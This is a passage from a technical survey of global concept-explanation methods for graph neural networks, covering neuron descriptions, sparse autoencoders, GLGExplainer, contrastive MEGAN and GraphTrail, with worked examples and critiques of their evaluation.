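With 30 base concepts and their negations, there are 60 building blocks and 60 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 864,000 ways to write a description with three of them. Xuanyuan and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the ten best descriptions of each length and extends those. The search scores 60 single concepts and then 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 candidates in each of the two further steps, or 2,460 in total.

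A beam search can miss the best description if all its shorter versions score too poorly to stay in the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) raises this problem for earlier work and presents a search that always finds the description with the highest IoU. That search would need adapting to the score used here, which has an extra factor.

### The sets that a neuron returns

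Each neuron defines the set of nodes on which it fires, and therefore also the set of graphs that contain at least one such node. This fits the general definition of a concept extractor, with one concept per neuron. The sets can overlap because a node can activate many neurons at once. The neuron's logical description serves as an interpretation of its set, as in GCI.

### Ranking neurons for a class

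In the networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied, the READOUT step sums each neuron's activations over all nodes. One linear layer then multiplies these sums by weights to give a score for each class. To explain a class, they select the neurons with a positive weight for it and report the best description of each. They use the weight as one measure of the neuron's contribution. For individual predictions, they also train a mask that gives each neuron a value between 0 and 1 so that the masked network still predicts the class.

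A positive weight is a poor criterion for including a neuron in a class's explanation when the neuron has positive weights for both classes. If the weights are 0.5 for "mutagenic" and 0.6 for "not mutagenic", the neuron appears in the explanation of the first class although it contributes more to the second. Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons with two positive weights in one of their datasets. To study which neurons matter, they used a better measure, the variance of a neuron's contributions to the classes. With a summed activation of 8, the contributions in this example are 4 and 4.8, and their variance is 0.16. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would give contributions of 4 and −4, with a variance of 16.

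A concept activation map displays a neuron on an actual graph. The importance of node $i$ for class $y$ is

$$\eta_i = \frac{\partial\,\text{score}_y}{\partial n_k}\cdot h_i$$

where $n_k$ is the neuron's pooled value. With sum pooling and a linear last layer, the derivative is simply the weight. The importance of an edge is the sum of the values at its two ends. For the neuron in the nitrobenzene example, a weight of 0.5 gives 1.5 for the nitrogen, 1 for each oxygen and 2.5 for each bond between them, so the nitro group stands out in the drawing. For each neuron, the method draws the graph that contains its single strongest activation. Like GCExplainer's five central members, this is a favourable choice, and it says little about the nodes on which the neuron fires weakly.

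### Rings, experts and film genres

The experiments use four datasets with two classes each: MUTAG, REDDIT-BINARY, PROTEINS and IMDB-BINARY. In IMDB-BINARY, the nodes are actors, edges link actors who appeared together, and the task is to tell action films from romances. Each network has two or three layers of 64 neurons. The networks for REDDIT-BINARY use graph convolutional layers. The others use the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a small neural network.

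| Dataset | Neuron | What it appears to detect | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0 | Carbon rings | For mutagenic |
| MUTAG | 50 | Nitro groups | For mutagenic |
| MUTAG | 22 | Atoms outside carbon rings and nitro groups | Against mutagenic |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 51 | A few users answering many others | For question-and-answer |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 46 | Users more than one step from a hub | Against discussion |
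| IMDB-BINARY | 21 | Actors with at most 7 neighbours | For action |
| IMDB-BINARY | 12 | Actors with at most 5 neighbours | For romance |

In PROTEINS, the neurons responded mainly to which of three node types was common in the surroundings.

These findings are plausible, but some of the labels go beyond the descriptions. No base concept for MUTAG mentions a ring, so "carbon ring" is the researchers' reading of a statement about neighbouring atoms and their degrees, which could also be true of carbons in a chain. The nitro detector is also less informative than it looks, because MUTAG comes from a study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so nitro groups should be common in both classes.

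Neurons 21 and 12 in IMDB-BINARY show the limits of analysing one neuron at a time. An actor with at most five neighbours activates both neurons, which have opposing effects, while an actor with six or seven activates only neuron 21. If the two effects are about equally strong, they cancel out when both neurons are active, so only having six or seven neighbours counts towards "action". Neither neuron represents that concept on its own. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the network relies on subtle differences in the size of small communities, but their method has no step that combines neurons.

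The paper also compares its explanations with those of XGNN, which generates a graph for each class. XGNN produced no carbon rings for MUTAG and only a single node for action films. The logical descriptions are clearly more useful in these cases, although the comparison involved no users.

### How well the descriptions fit

Xuanyuan and colleagues call the score of a neuron's best description its interpretability. They trained ten networks per dataset and found that, for MUTAG and REDDIT-BINARY, most neurons scored near 0.5. The neurons that mattered most for the predictions also scored about 0.5. The score multiplies two fractions, so even an IoU of 0.7 and an activation share of 0.7 give only 0.49. Still, such a description gets many nodes wrong, so the paper's claim of "strong alignment" overstates the results for these two datasets.

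In IMDB-BINARY, many neurons had a perfect score of 1. A tautology such as "is(C) OR NOT is(C)" perfectly describes a neuron that fires everywhere, so a perfect score is more impressive for a neuron with a specific degree limit. A count of the neurons that fire everywhere would help in judging the high scores.

A good fit for each neuron also does not guarantee that the descriptions together account for the network, and the paper reports neither completeness nor fidelity. One way to measure fidelity would be to replace each neuron's activations with a fixed value where its description is true and 0 elsewhere, run the final layer, and count how many predictions stay the same.

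### Longer training, lower scores

Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks on MUTAG and REDDIT-BINARY for 1 to 400 epochs (passes through the training data). The average interpretability of the neurons generally fell as training went on. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but their neurons differed markedly in interpretability. On REDDIT-BINARY, accuracy rose during the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. Later, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy improved little. In networks with ten layers, interpretability also declined from the early layers to the late ones.

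The paper suggests a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the fixed vocabulary of base concepts could produce the same pattern. These concepts describe a node's surroundings up to two steps away, whereas a neuron in the tenth layer can draw on nodes ten steps away. Such a neuron may respond to something simple that the vocabulary can't express. Adding base concepts that reach further, such as membership of a ring, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

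If barely trained networks have the most describable neurons, a high score is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Even a neuron with random weights adds up the features of neighbouring nodes, so it may well match a statement such as "next to two carbons".

### Neurons or clusters

The neuron method has two advantages over k-means on activations. First, a node can belong to several concepts, whereas k-means assigns it to one cluster. A nitrogen atom, for example, can activate both a nitro detector and a neuron for atoms attached to rings. Second, each concept comes with a description and a score, so the user doesn't have to guess its meaning from drawings. The user also doesn't have to choose $k$, but the method produces one concept per neuron whether or not the concepts are distinct. In the MUTAG network, at least three neurons were nitro detectors with slightly different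 descriptions.

The main disadvantage is that individual neurons may not be the right units to describe. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0) for nitro groups and (0, 1) for rings. Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and rotating the weights of the last layer the same way leaves every prediction unchanged. The distances between vectors also stay the same, so k-means returns the same clusters. But the second neuron now has the same value for nitro groups and rings, so its best description would be an odd "nitro OR ring". The concepts that the neuron method returns therefore depend on how the network distributes information across its neurons.

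Training can produce such mixtures even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, built graphs from triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One label required a triangle and a hexagon, the other a square and a pentagon. They trained each type of network 250 times and used linear classifiers to find, for each shape, the direction in activation space that best indicated whether a node was in it. Even with 16 neurons for four shapes, at least two directions nearly coincided (a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value) in 87.8% of the graph convolutional networks with mean pooling, usually those for triangles and squares or for pentagons and hexagons. The same happened in 44.4% of GINs.

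Taking the maximum over nodes instead of the mean lowered these figures to 78.8% and 41.2%. Pertl and colleagues argue that one neuron cannot represent two shapes under max pooling, because the maximum keeps only the larger activation. In a separate experiment, pooling closer to a maximum also made the features align with individual neurons. The networks in the 2022 study used sum pooling, which does not have this effect.

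One response is to look at several neurons together. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) search each hidden layer for rules about which neurons are active, and choose a small set that covers all the input graphs. They then describe the rules in terms of interpretable features.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are another response. Researchers already use them to interpret language models. An autoencoder of this kind learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

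$$v_i \approx W\alpha_i + b,\qquad \alpha_i \text{ has at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, called features, and $\alpha_i$ gives the strength of each feature at node $i$. Suppose the dictionary for two neurons contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are active in the vector (1.2, 1.6), but the autoencoder can write it as twice the third feature. Like a neuron, each feature picks out a set of nodes, and the dictionary can have many more features than the network has neurons.

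MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this to GraphCast, DeepMind's GNN weather model, whose 40,962 nodes form a mesh over the globe. They ran it on 40 years of weather data and rebuilt the 512-number vectors at the eighth of its 16 layers from 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at a node. One feature matched human-labelled tropical cyclones far better than any single neuron did, with an F1 score of 0.48 compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. They call that neuron essentially random, but its score doesn't establish this. Only about one node in 10,000 is a cyclone node, so a neuron that fired on every cyclone node and on only 2% of the others would also score 0.01.

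They also changed the feature during ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, scaling it by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors produced a stronger storm and lower factors a weaker one. The storm kept roughly its usual path and still weakened over land, except at the highest factor, which gave an unphysical result. This is direct evidence that the model uses the feature, which a match with labels cannot provide. Other features were less useful. Some followed the layout of the mesh, where certain nodes have more and longer connections, instead of the weather.

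*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) applies a similar approach to a GNN that simulates fluids, and compares sparse features with principal components and the raw vectors as ways to adjust the simulation.

For molecules, the evidence is more mixed. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a graph network that designs molecules step by step. They trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the pooled vectors of 32,054 molecules. Because each vector represents a whole molecule, each feature picks out a set of whole molecules. In one run, separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine and boron. Only 0.3% of the molecules contain boron, so k-means would probably not give them their own cluster.

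But most features changed when A S and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was 0.237, barely above the 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of the features, about 28, had a match above 0.5. Users should therefore check that a feature reappears in a second run before interpreting it.

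They also tested a network of the same design with random weights. Linear classifiers predicted properties such as size and polarity from its vectors almost as well as from the trained network's. They did not train an autoencoder on the random network, so the halogen detectors may reflect only the input, which already includes each atom's element.

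## GLGExplainer and contrastive clustering: grouping the subgraphs behind single predictions

A node's vector may depend on only a few of the atoms in the neighbourhood that GCExplainer draws around it. Azzolin and colleagues' GLGExplainer (Global Logic-based GNN Explainer) avoids this problem by first looking for the part of each graph that mattered for the prediction. It cuts out these parts, groups them, and produces a logical formula over the groups for each class. For a network that detects mutagenic molecules, the formula might be "mutagenic if there is a nitro group".

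### Scoring edges and cutting out pieces

A local explainer called PGExplainer finds the important parts. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, designed it to give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion subsets of bonds, far too many to try one by one, so PGExplainer trains a small network to score each edge from the vectors at its two ends:

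$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j]\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the GNN's final vectors for the two nodes, and $\sigma$ maps the score to between 0 and 1. During training, PGExplainer weakens each edge according to its score and some random noise, then runs the GNN on the weakened graph. It penalises changes in the prediction and large explanations, so only the edges that the prediction depends on should keep high weights. The same small network scores the edges of every graph, which makes PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

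The next step uses the edge weights to select subgraphs. Luo and colleagues kept a fixed number of top edges, usually the number in the motif they expected to find, which doesn't work when some graphs contain two motifs and others none. Azzolin and colleagues instead sort a graph's weights from highest to lowest and cut at the first drop of at least 40%. With weights of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35, the cut falls between 0.85 and 0.40. The edges above the cut may form several unconnected pieces, and each piece counts as a separate local explanation. A graph with a house and a grid in separate places should therefore yield two explanations.

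### From pieces to a formula

A second, small GNN turns each piece into a vector $e$ of ten numbers. The same space contains $m$ prototypes $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, which are points that start at random positions and move during training. Each prototype stands for one concept. A piece belongs to concept $i$ to the degree

$$a_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+1}{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

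where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.01 and 1, then $r$ is about 101 for the near one and 2 for the far one, so the degrees are 0.98 and 0.02. GLGExplainer then rounds the largest degree to 1 and the others to 0.

To describe a whole graph, GLGExplainer takes the largest value in each position across the vectors for the graph's pieces. If the three concepts are house, grid and wheel, a house piece (1, 0, 0) and a grid piece (0, 1, 0) combine to (1, 1, 0). A second house would change nothing, so the formulas cannot depend on how many houses there are.

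This concept vector goes into a Logic Explained Network, the same kind of model that Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues used for tissue images. GLGExplainer uses the version from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) and trains it to reproduce the GNN's prediction from the vector. It then records the network's output for every combination of concepts that occurs in the data. If the output for (1, 1, 0) is class 1, the formula for class 1 gets the clause "house AND grid AND NOT wheel". GLGExplainer joins the clauses for each class with OR.

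Rounding ensures that the formula describes what the logic network does. Without it, the logic network could assign a piece with degrees (0.9, 0.1) and another with degrees (0.6, 0.4) to different classes, even though a formula would count both as members of the first concept. When Azzolin and colleagues turned rounding off, the logic network's predictions still matched the GNN's, but the fidelity of the extracted formulas fell to less than half. A penalty for undecided assignments did not achieve the same result. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes its adjustments from the unrounded degrees.

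### What the training rewards

The embedding network, the prototypes and the logic network all train together on one loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{surr}} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

- $L_{\text{surr}}$ penalises the logic network for disagreeing with the GNN. If it gives the GNN's answer a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-(1-p)^2\log p$. This is 0.173 for $p=0.5$ but only 0.001 for $p=0.9$, so the training concentrates on the graphs that the logic network finds difficult.
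- $L_{R1}$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest piece. It keeps prototypes from ending up where there are no pieces.
- $L_{R2}$ is the average squared distance from each piece to its nearest prototype. It draws every piece towards some prototype.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small, at 0.09 and 0.00099. None of the terms compares the structure of two pieces, so a house and a wheel can end up in the same group if merging them does not harm the logic network.

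### Houses, grids and wheels

Azzolin and colleagues created the BAMultiShapes dataset to test whether an explainer can find combinations of concepts. It has 1,000 Barabási-Albert graphs, to which they attached houses, grids and wheels. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three motifs, and to class 0 otherwise. No single motif determines the class, so a list of motifs would be an incomplete explanation.

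The GLGExplainer paper also uses Mutagenicity and a new dataset of contacts between people in a hospital. Sensors worn in a geriatric ward in Lyon recorded face-to-face contacts over four days in December 2010. Each graph covers five minutes and contains everyone within three steps of one doctor or nurse. The GNN receives everyone else's role (doctor, nurse, patient or administrator) and predicts whether the central person is a doctor or a nurse.

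| Dataset | Prototypes | GNN accuracy | Fidelity | Formula accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

All values are for test data. Fidelity compares the logic network with the GNN, while formula accuracy compares the formulas with the true labels, so it is a form of completeness. Purity is the version based on motif labels, averaged over the groups. Fidelity and formula accuracy are averages over five runs, but purity comes only from the best run, so we cannot tell from the table whether the same groups would appear again. Later tests were less favourable. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reports that the explanations can differ substantially between runs, and in experiments by Armgaan and colleagues, GLGExplainer produced no formula or ran out of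 memory on six of eight node-classification datasets.

For the hospital contacts, the formulas associate nurses with contacts among nurses and patients, and doctors with contacts among doctors. These associations are plausible, but the logic network's task was simple because each graph has at most one concept. Azzolin and colleagues removed every piece that did not contain the central person, and only one connected piece can contain a given person. The published formulas therefore only assign three groups to one class and one group to the other.

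To choose the number of prototypes $m$, Azzolin and colleagues took the smallest value with satisfactory fidelity and purity on validation data. These are the results for BAMultiShapes and the hospital contacts:

| Dataset | Score | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=6$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | Fidelity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| BAMultiShapes | Purity | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
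| Hospital contacts | Fidelity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hospital contacts | Purity | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Fidelity hardly changes with $m$, while purity more than doubles on BAMultiShapes. Two very mixed groups are nearly enough to reproduce the GNN's predictions, so high fidelity is no evidence that the groups make sense to a person. The choice of $m$ therefore depended mainly on purity, which requires a label for every piece. The labels for BAMultiShapes come from the known motifs, and for the hospital data, Azzolin and colleagues labelled the pieces by the types of people in them. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would have to find a similar way to label the pieces.

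### The graphs with all three motifs

On BAMultiShapes, GLGExplainer revealed an error in the GNN. Its formulas put graphs with all three motifs in class 1, although the rule behind the dataset puts them in class 0. The formulas described the GNN correctly, since it misclassified every training graph of this kind. The GNN's accuracy was 0.85 on graphs with only a grid and at least 0.98 on the other combinations. The test set happened to contain no graphs with all three motifs, so the GNN's test accuracy of 0.99 did not reflect this error.

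This is good evidence that the formulas can describe the GNN's behaviour and not just the dataset. However, seeing the error took some interpretation, because the raw formula for class 1 has no clause with three separate motifs. One of the six groups contains pieces with two motifs each. Azzolin and colleagues apparently got the clause with all three by taking a clause that combined this group with a single motif and replacing the group's number with the shapes in it.

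In an earlier version of the work, Azzolin and colleagues drew the same conclusion from weaker evidence. Before training the explainer, they discarded every graph that the GNN misclassified, which removed all the graphs with three motifs. The formula for class 0 therefore could not have included the case with all three motifs, whatever the GNN had learned, yet they took its absence as a sign that GLGExplainer was explaining the GNN.

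Azzolin and colleagues also argue that the method follows the GNN because, on the training data, fidelity is higher than formula accuracy for all three datasets (0.96 and 0.92 on BAMultiShapes, for example). The comparison is not quite fair, because fidelity evaluates the logic network, while accuracy evaluates the formulas. A graph counts as an error for the formulas whenever it satisfies no clause or satisfies clauses for both classes, and this stricter rule could explain part of the gap. Comparing the formulas with both the labels and the GNN's predictions, under the same rule, would settle whether the method follows the GNN.

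### Groups that come from a second network

GLGExplainer uses a second network to determine which pieces are alike, whereas k-means on activation vectors uses distances inside the GNN. The GNN's vectors still influence the edge weights, and its predictions are the training target. Changing the second network can change the groups even if the GNN and the pieces stay the same. When Azzolin and colleagues tried four designs for this network on BAMultiShapes, one that relies on attention could not learn a useful embedding because the nodes had no informative features.

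Training on predictions does have an advantage. K-means can group pieces by a property that the classifier doesn't use, as in the earlier example with squares. GLGExplainer's training doesn't push it to separate pieces that make no difference to the predictions.

It also does not need to separate different structures that lead to the same prediction. If PGExplainer marks two motifs and the edges between them, they form a single piece, and one group on BAMultiShapes collects all such pieces (house with grid, house with wheel, and grid with wheel). Any two motifs mean class 1, so one group is enough for the logic network. The published purity has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.24, which would fit five groups with a purity of 0.98 and a sixth that mixes three kinds evenly, with a purity of 0.33.

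GLGExplainer would merge the three pairs even if the GNN represented them differently, which it may well do. The group therefore doesn't show that the GNN has a concept of "two motifs". Comparing the GNN's activation vectors for the three kinds of graph could show whether it represents them differently.

Errors in the local explanations also carry over into the formulas. In an example from Azzolin and colleagues, which uses a version of BAMultiShapes with a third class, one group contained about 20 pieces that showed only the outer border of a grid, nearly all of them from class 1. PGExplainer had left out the inside of the grid and the second motif in the graph. The formula for class 1 includes this group as a separate clause, so a reader could conclude that the border of a grid is enough for class 1, although a graph whose only motif is a whole grid belongs to class 0.

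Azzolin and colleagues suggest that fidelity could measure the quality of the local explanations, since the logic network cannot match the GNN if the extracted subgraphs show no pattern related to the class. Low fidelity would be a warning, but fidelity can also be high when the explanations are flawed. It averaged 0.97 on the three-class dataset even though the grids were incomplete. PGExplainer scores edges using vectors that already contain information about the rest of the graph, so it can cut the same motif differently depending on the class. The shape of the cut then helps predict the GNN's answer, even if the GNN never used that shape.

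### Nitro groups and everything else

On Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer used two prototypes. The pieces near one of them are nitro groups, and the pieces near the other are all the rest, which Azzolin and colleagues label "Others". The formula for the mutagenic class is

$$\text{NO}_2 \lor (\text{Others} \land \text{NO}_2)$$

which is true exactly when there is a nitro piece, so it reduces to "NO₂". The formula for the other class reduces to "Others and no NO₂".

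The perfect purity overstates how alike the fragments in the "Others" group are, because "Others" counts as a label like any other. The examples shown for this group include fragments with different combinations of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur. An edit distance, as in GCExplainer, would have revealed this variety.

The nitro concept is also partly a result of how the researchers prepared the subgraphs. For this dataset, they chose the threshold at which PGExplainer's edges best matched the known motifs, instead of cutting at a sudden drop in the weights. Luo and colleagues had defined these motifs as NO₂ and NH₂ groups and treated carbon rings as background, because rings occur in both classes. A threshold that favours nitro groups makes a nitro concept easier to find, but it may make it harder to find fused rings, another known sign of mutagenicity.

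The logic network disagrees with the GNN on 19% of the test molecules, so a rule based on nitro groups leaves many of the GNN's predictions unexplained. A direct search for nitro groups would be a useful baseline. If it also agreed with the GNN about 81% of the time, the prototypes and the logic network would have added nothing to what chemists already knew.

### A network with built-in explanations

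Teufel and Friederich (2024), in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, also group the subgraphs behind single predictions, but they object to explaining one black box with another. Their method needs no separate local explainer because the network that makes the predictions also marks the important nodes and edges. However, the method cannot explain an already trained GNN, so users have to train a network of this kind from the start.

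The network extends MEGAN (multi-explanation graph attention network), which Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022) designed to explain numerical predictions, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. A single set of importance weights would highlight both a carbon ring, which lowers solubility, and a hydroxyl group, which raises it, without distinguishing their effects. MEGAN therefore has separate explanation channels for negative and positive evidence when it predicts a number, and one channel per class when it classifies.

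Each channel $k$ gives every node $i$ an importance $v_{ik}$ between 0 and 1, based on how much attention the network pays to different edges. The channel's vector for the graph is the weighted sum

$$h^{(k)} = \sum_i v_{ik}\, h_i$$

and the final layers make the prediction from the vectors of all the channels. Nodes with an importance near 0 contribute almost nothing, so each vector mainly describes the subgraph that its channel highlights.

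To ensure that the "positive" channel contains positive evidence, an additional training term requires the network to approximate the target from the importance values alone. For graphs with above-average targets, for example, the sum of the values in the positive channel has to predict the target. This usually works, but Teufel and colleagues occasionally saw evidence appear faintly in the wrong channel or the two channels swap roles. They recommend switching off one channel at a time after training to check for this. If switching off the negative channel raises the predicted solubility from −3 to −1, that channel was lowering the prediction, as intended.

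### Contrastive training

Vectors that are good for prediction are not necessarily good for finding motifs. Teufel and Friederich note that a network with three classes would tend to arrange its vectors in three clusters, one per class, however many motifs there are. GLGExplainer's group of mixed pairs shows the same tendency. Teufel and Friederich therefore add a training term that does not depend on the prediction target.

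An extra network for each channel first maps $h^{(k)}$ to a longer vector $z$ of length 1. The training then makes a second version $z^+$ of the same explanation by adding random noise to the importance values and setting the nodes below a threshold to 0. The vectors $z_b^-$ of the other graphs in the training batch serve as contrasts. The loss is

$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)+\sum_b \exp(z\cdot z_b^-/\tau)}$$

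where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the differences count. Suppose $\tau=0.5$, the similarity to the second version is 0.9, and the similarities to two other graphs are 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is 0.70. If the network moves the more similar of the two graphs away, so that its similarity falls to 0.1 as well, the loss drops to 0.34.

The vector should thus depend on the highlighted subgraph, not on small changes in the importance values or on the rest of the graph. Two graphs with the same highlighted motif give the extra network similar inputs, so their vectors should end up close together. But the loss does not directly reward this. It treats any two different graphs in a batch as contrasts and pushes their vectors apart, even if both graphs contain a house. This may be one reason the method tends to split a motif into several clusters.

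### Clusters, prototypes and hypotheses

Teufel and Friederich find the concepts by applying HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN, to the vectors of each channel. HDBSCAN does not require the user to choose the number of clusters. It is less suitable for small datasets because density is hard to estimate from a few points.

Each cluster then gets three additions:

- The average contribution is the average change in the prediction when the network ignores the channel for each member of the cluster. It gives the direction and the size of the effect.
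- The prototype is a small graph that stands for the cluster. A genetic algorithm starts from the members' full graphs, randomly deletes nodes and edges, and keeps the best results. It looks for the smallest graph whose vector is still close enough to the centre of the cluster. In GLGExplainer, by contrast, a prototype is only a point in the embedding space.
- For molecules, GPT-4 receives the prototype as text along with the average contribution, and suggests why this structure might have that effect.

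The average contribution is more direct evidence than a resemblance to known chemistry because it comes from intervening on the network. However, it measures the combined effect of everything in the channel. If a molecule has two groups that both raise its solubility, switching off the positive channel removes both effects.

### Motifs in artificial graphs

Teufel and Friederich first tested the method on BA2Motifs, where each of 1,000 graphs contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The network classified all the test graphs correctly, and every cluster contained only houses or only cycles. But the method produced 14 clusters for the two motifs, and clusters of the same motif differed in how it was attached to the rest of the graph.

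The RbMotifs dataset tests the prediction of a number. Its 10,000 graphs have coloured nodes and may contain two mainly blue motifs, which lower the target, and two mainly red ones, which raise it. The method recovered all four, and its estimates of their effects were close to the true values:

| Cluster | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-green triangle | −1 | −1.1 |
| Blue-yellow star | −2 | −2 |
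| Both together | −3 | −3 |

The last row correctly shows that the effects add up. None of GLGExplainer's datasets involves predicting a number, and its formulas cannot express the size of an effect.

With the contrastive term and the other changes to the network, HDBSCAN found 18.6 clusters on average over five runs, compared with 7.8 for the original MEGAN. Prediction accuracy stayed about the same. The four motifs and the two pairs of the same colour make only six groups, although the paper treats more clusters as better. Several clusters showed the same pair of red motifs, and in one of them the prototype had partly merged the two. The original network's count was closer to six, but we can't tell from the count alone whether its clusters matched the motifs.

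### Mutagenic and soluble molecules

The results for mutagenicity are much more detailed than GLGExplainer's. On a set of about 6,500 molecules, the evidence the method found for the mutagenic class included nitro groups, fused aromatic rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides. The evidence for the non-mutagenic class included trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups. All of these appear in a 2005 study by Kazius and colleagues, who linked 39 structures to mutagenicity and mentioned others that can suppress it.

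Teufel and Friederich conclude that their explanations are more fine-grained than those of GCExplainer and GLGExplainer. That is probably true of GLGExplainer, which had only two groups. The comparison with GCExplainer uses a few drawings from the original paper, although GCExplainer had returned 30 concepts on a different version of the dataset. The new method also found concepts that are not in the chemical literature, but Teufel and Friederich do not report how many, so we cannot tell what share of the clusters matches known chemistry. At least one result looks wrong, because haloalkenes, which have a halogen atom and a carbon-carbon double bond, appear as strong evidence for both classes.

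The solubility network was trained on about 10,000 molecules. Most clusters in the negative channel show aromatic rings or carbon chains, while the positive channel contains groups with oxygen or nitrogen, such as hydroxyl groups and amines. Chemists would expect this, since water molecules are polar and form hydrogen bonds.

Amines appear in two clusters, one for those at the end of a carbon chain and one for those attached to an aromatic ring. The highlighted group is the same in both, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted atoms cannot see why the clusters are separate. Teufel and Friederich explain that the threshold removes the surrounding nodes only after message passing, when the amine's atoms already carry information about their neighbours. This contradicts their aim of describing the highlighted subgraph alone, but they consider it useful in chemistry, where a group's effect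 depends on what it is attached to.

GPT-4's suggestions were sometimes sensible and sometimes wrong. In one case the prototype was an aromatic amine, where the nitrogen is attached to the outside of a carbon ring, but GPT-4 labeled it a pyridine, where the nitrogen is part of the ring. This method does not test its hypotheses, whereas GnnXemplar runs its rules on the data, which would expose many such mistakes. Teufel and Friederich warn that non-experts are unlikely to notice the errors.

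The method also has trouble with concepts that matter only in combination, because its channel training assumes that each structure is related to the target on its own. It can miss rules such as "exactly one of these two motifs", which are difficult for TCAV for the same reason. GLGExplainer could in principle express such a rule as "(house AND NOT grid) OR (grid AND NOT house)", if PGExplainer cut out both motifs correctly. Teufel and Friederich did not test their method on BAMultiShapes, where the class also depends on a combination of motifs.

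## GraphTrail and LogicXGNN: grouping by computation tree and neighbourhood structure

GCExplainer, GLGExplainer and the contrastive method compare pieces by the distance between their vectors, whereas GraphTrail and LogicXGNN rely mainly on exact matches. GraphTrail groups two nodes only if their computation trees are identical. LogicXGNN groups them only if their neighbourhoods have the same shape and their vectors fall on the same side of certain thresholds. Both methods then fit logical rules over the groups, as GLGExplainer does, but neither needs a local explainer.

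### Trees instead of subgraphs

*GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) uses computation trees as candidate concepts, because a molecule with 30 atoms has far too many possible subgraphs to test each one. A GNN computes a node's vector only from that node's computation tree, so the molecule has only 30 trees, one per atom. The Mutagenicity dataset has about 131,500 atoms in total, so it has at most that many different trees.

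To build the tree for a node, GraphTrail follows every path of up to $L$ steps from it, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers. Paths may revisit nodes. GraphTrail then merges the paths where their beginnings match. In the chain a–b–c with two layers, the tree for a has a at the root, b below it, and a and c below b. The tree for c has c at the root and the same nodes below. If all three nodes have the same features, these two trees are identical, so the chain has only two different trees, one for a and c and one for b.

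The network computes the same vector for every node in a group because their computation trees are identical. Checking whether two trees match is also easy. GraphTrail sorts the branches of each tree into a standard order, writes the result as a string, and compares the strings.

### Scoring the trees and fitting a formula

GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values, the kind of average that Yeh and colleagues use in ConceptSHAP. If $C$ is the set of all different trees, the value of tree $i$ is

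$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\big(V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big),\qquad V(S)=\sum_{G}\log p_S(y_G)$$

Here $p_S(y_G)$ is the probability the GNN assigns to the true class of graph $G$ when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in $S$.

Suppose there is one graph and two trees, A and B. The probability of the true class is 0.5 with neither tree, 0.8 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the logarithm of this probability by 0.47 if A comes first and by 0.59 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.53. B's Shapley value is 0.06.

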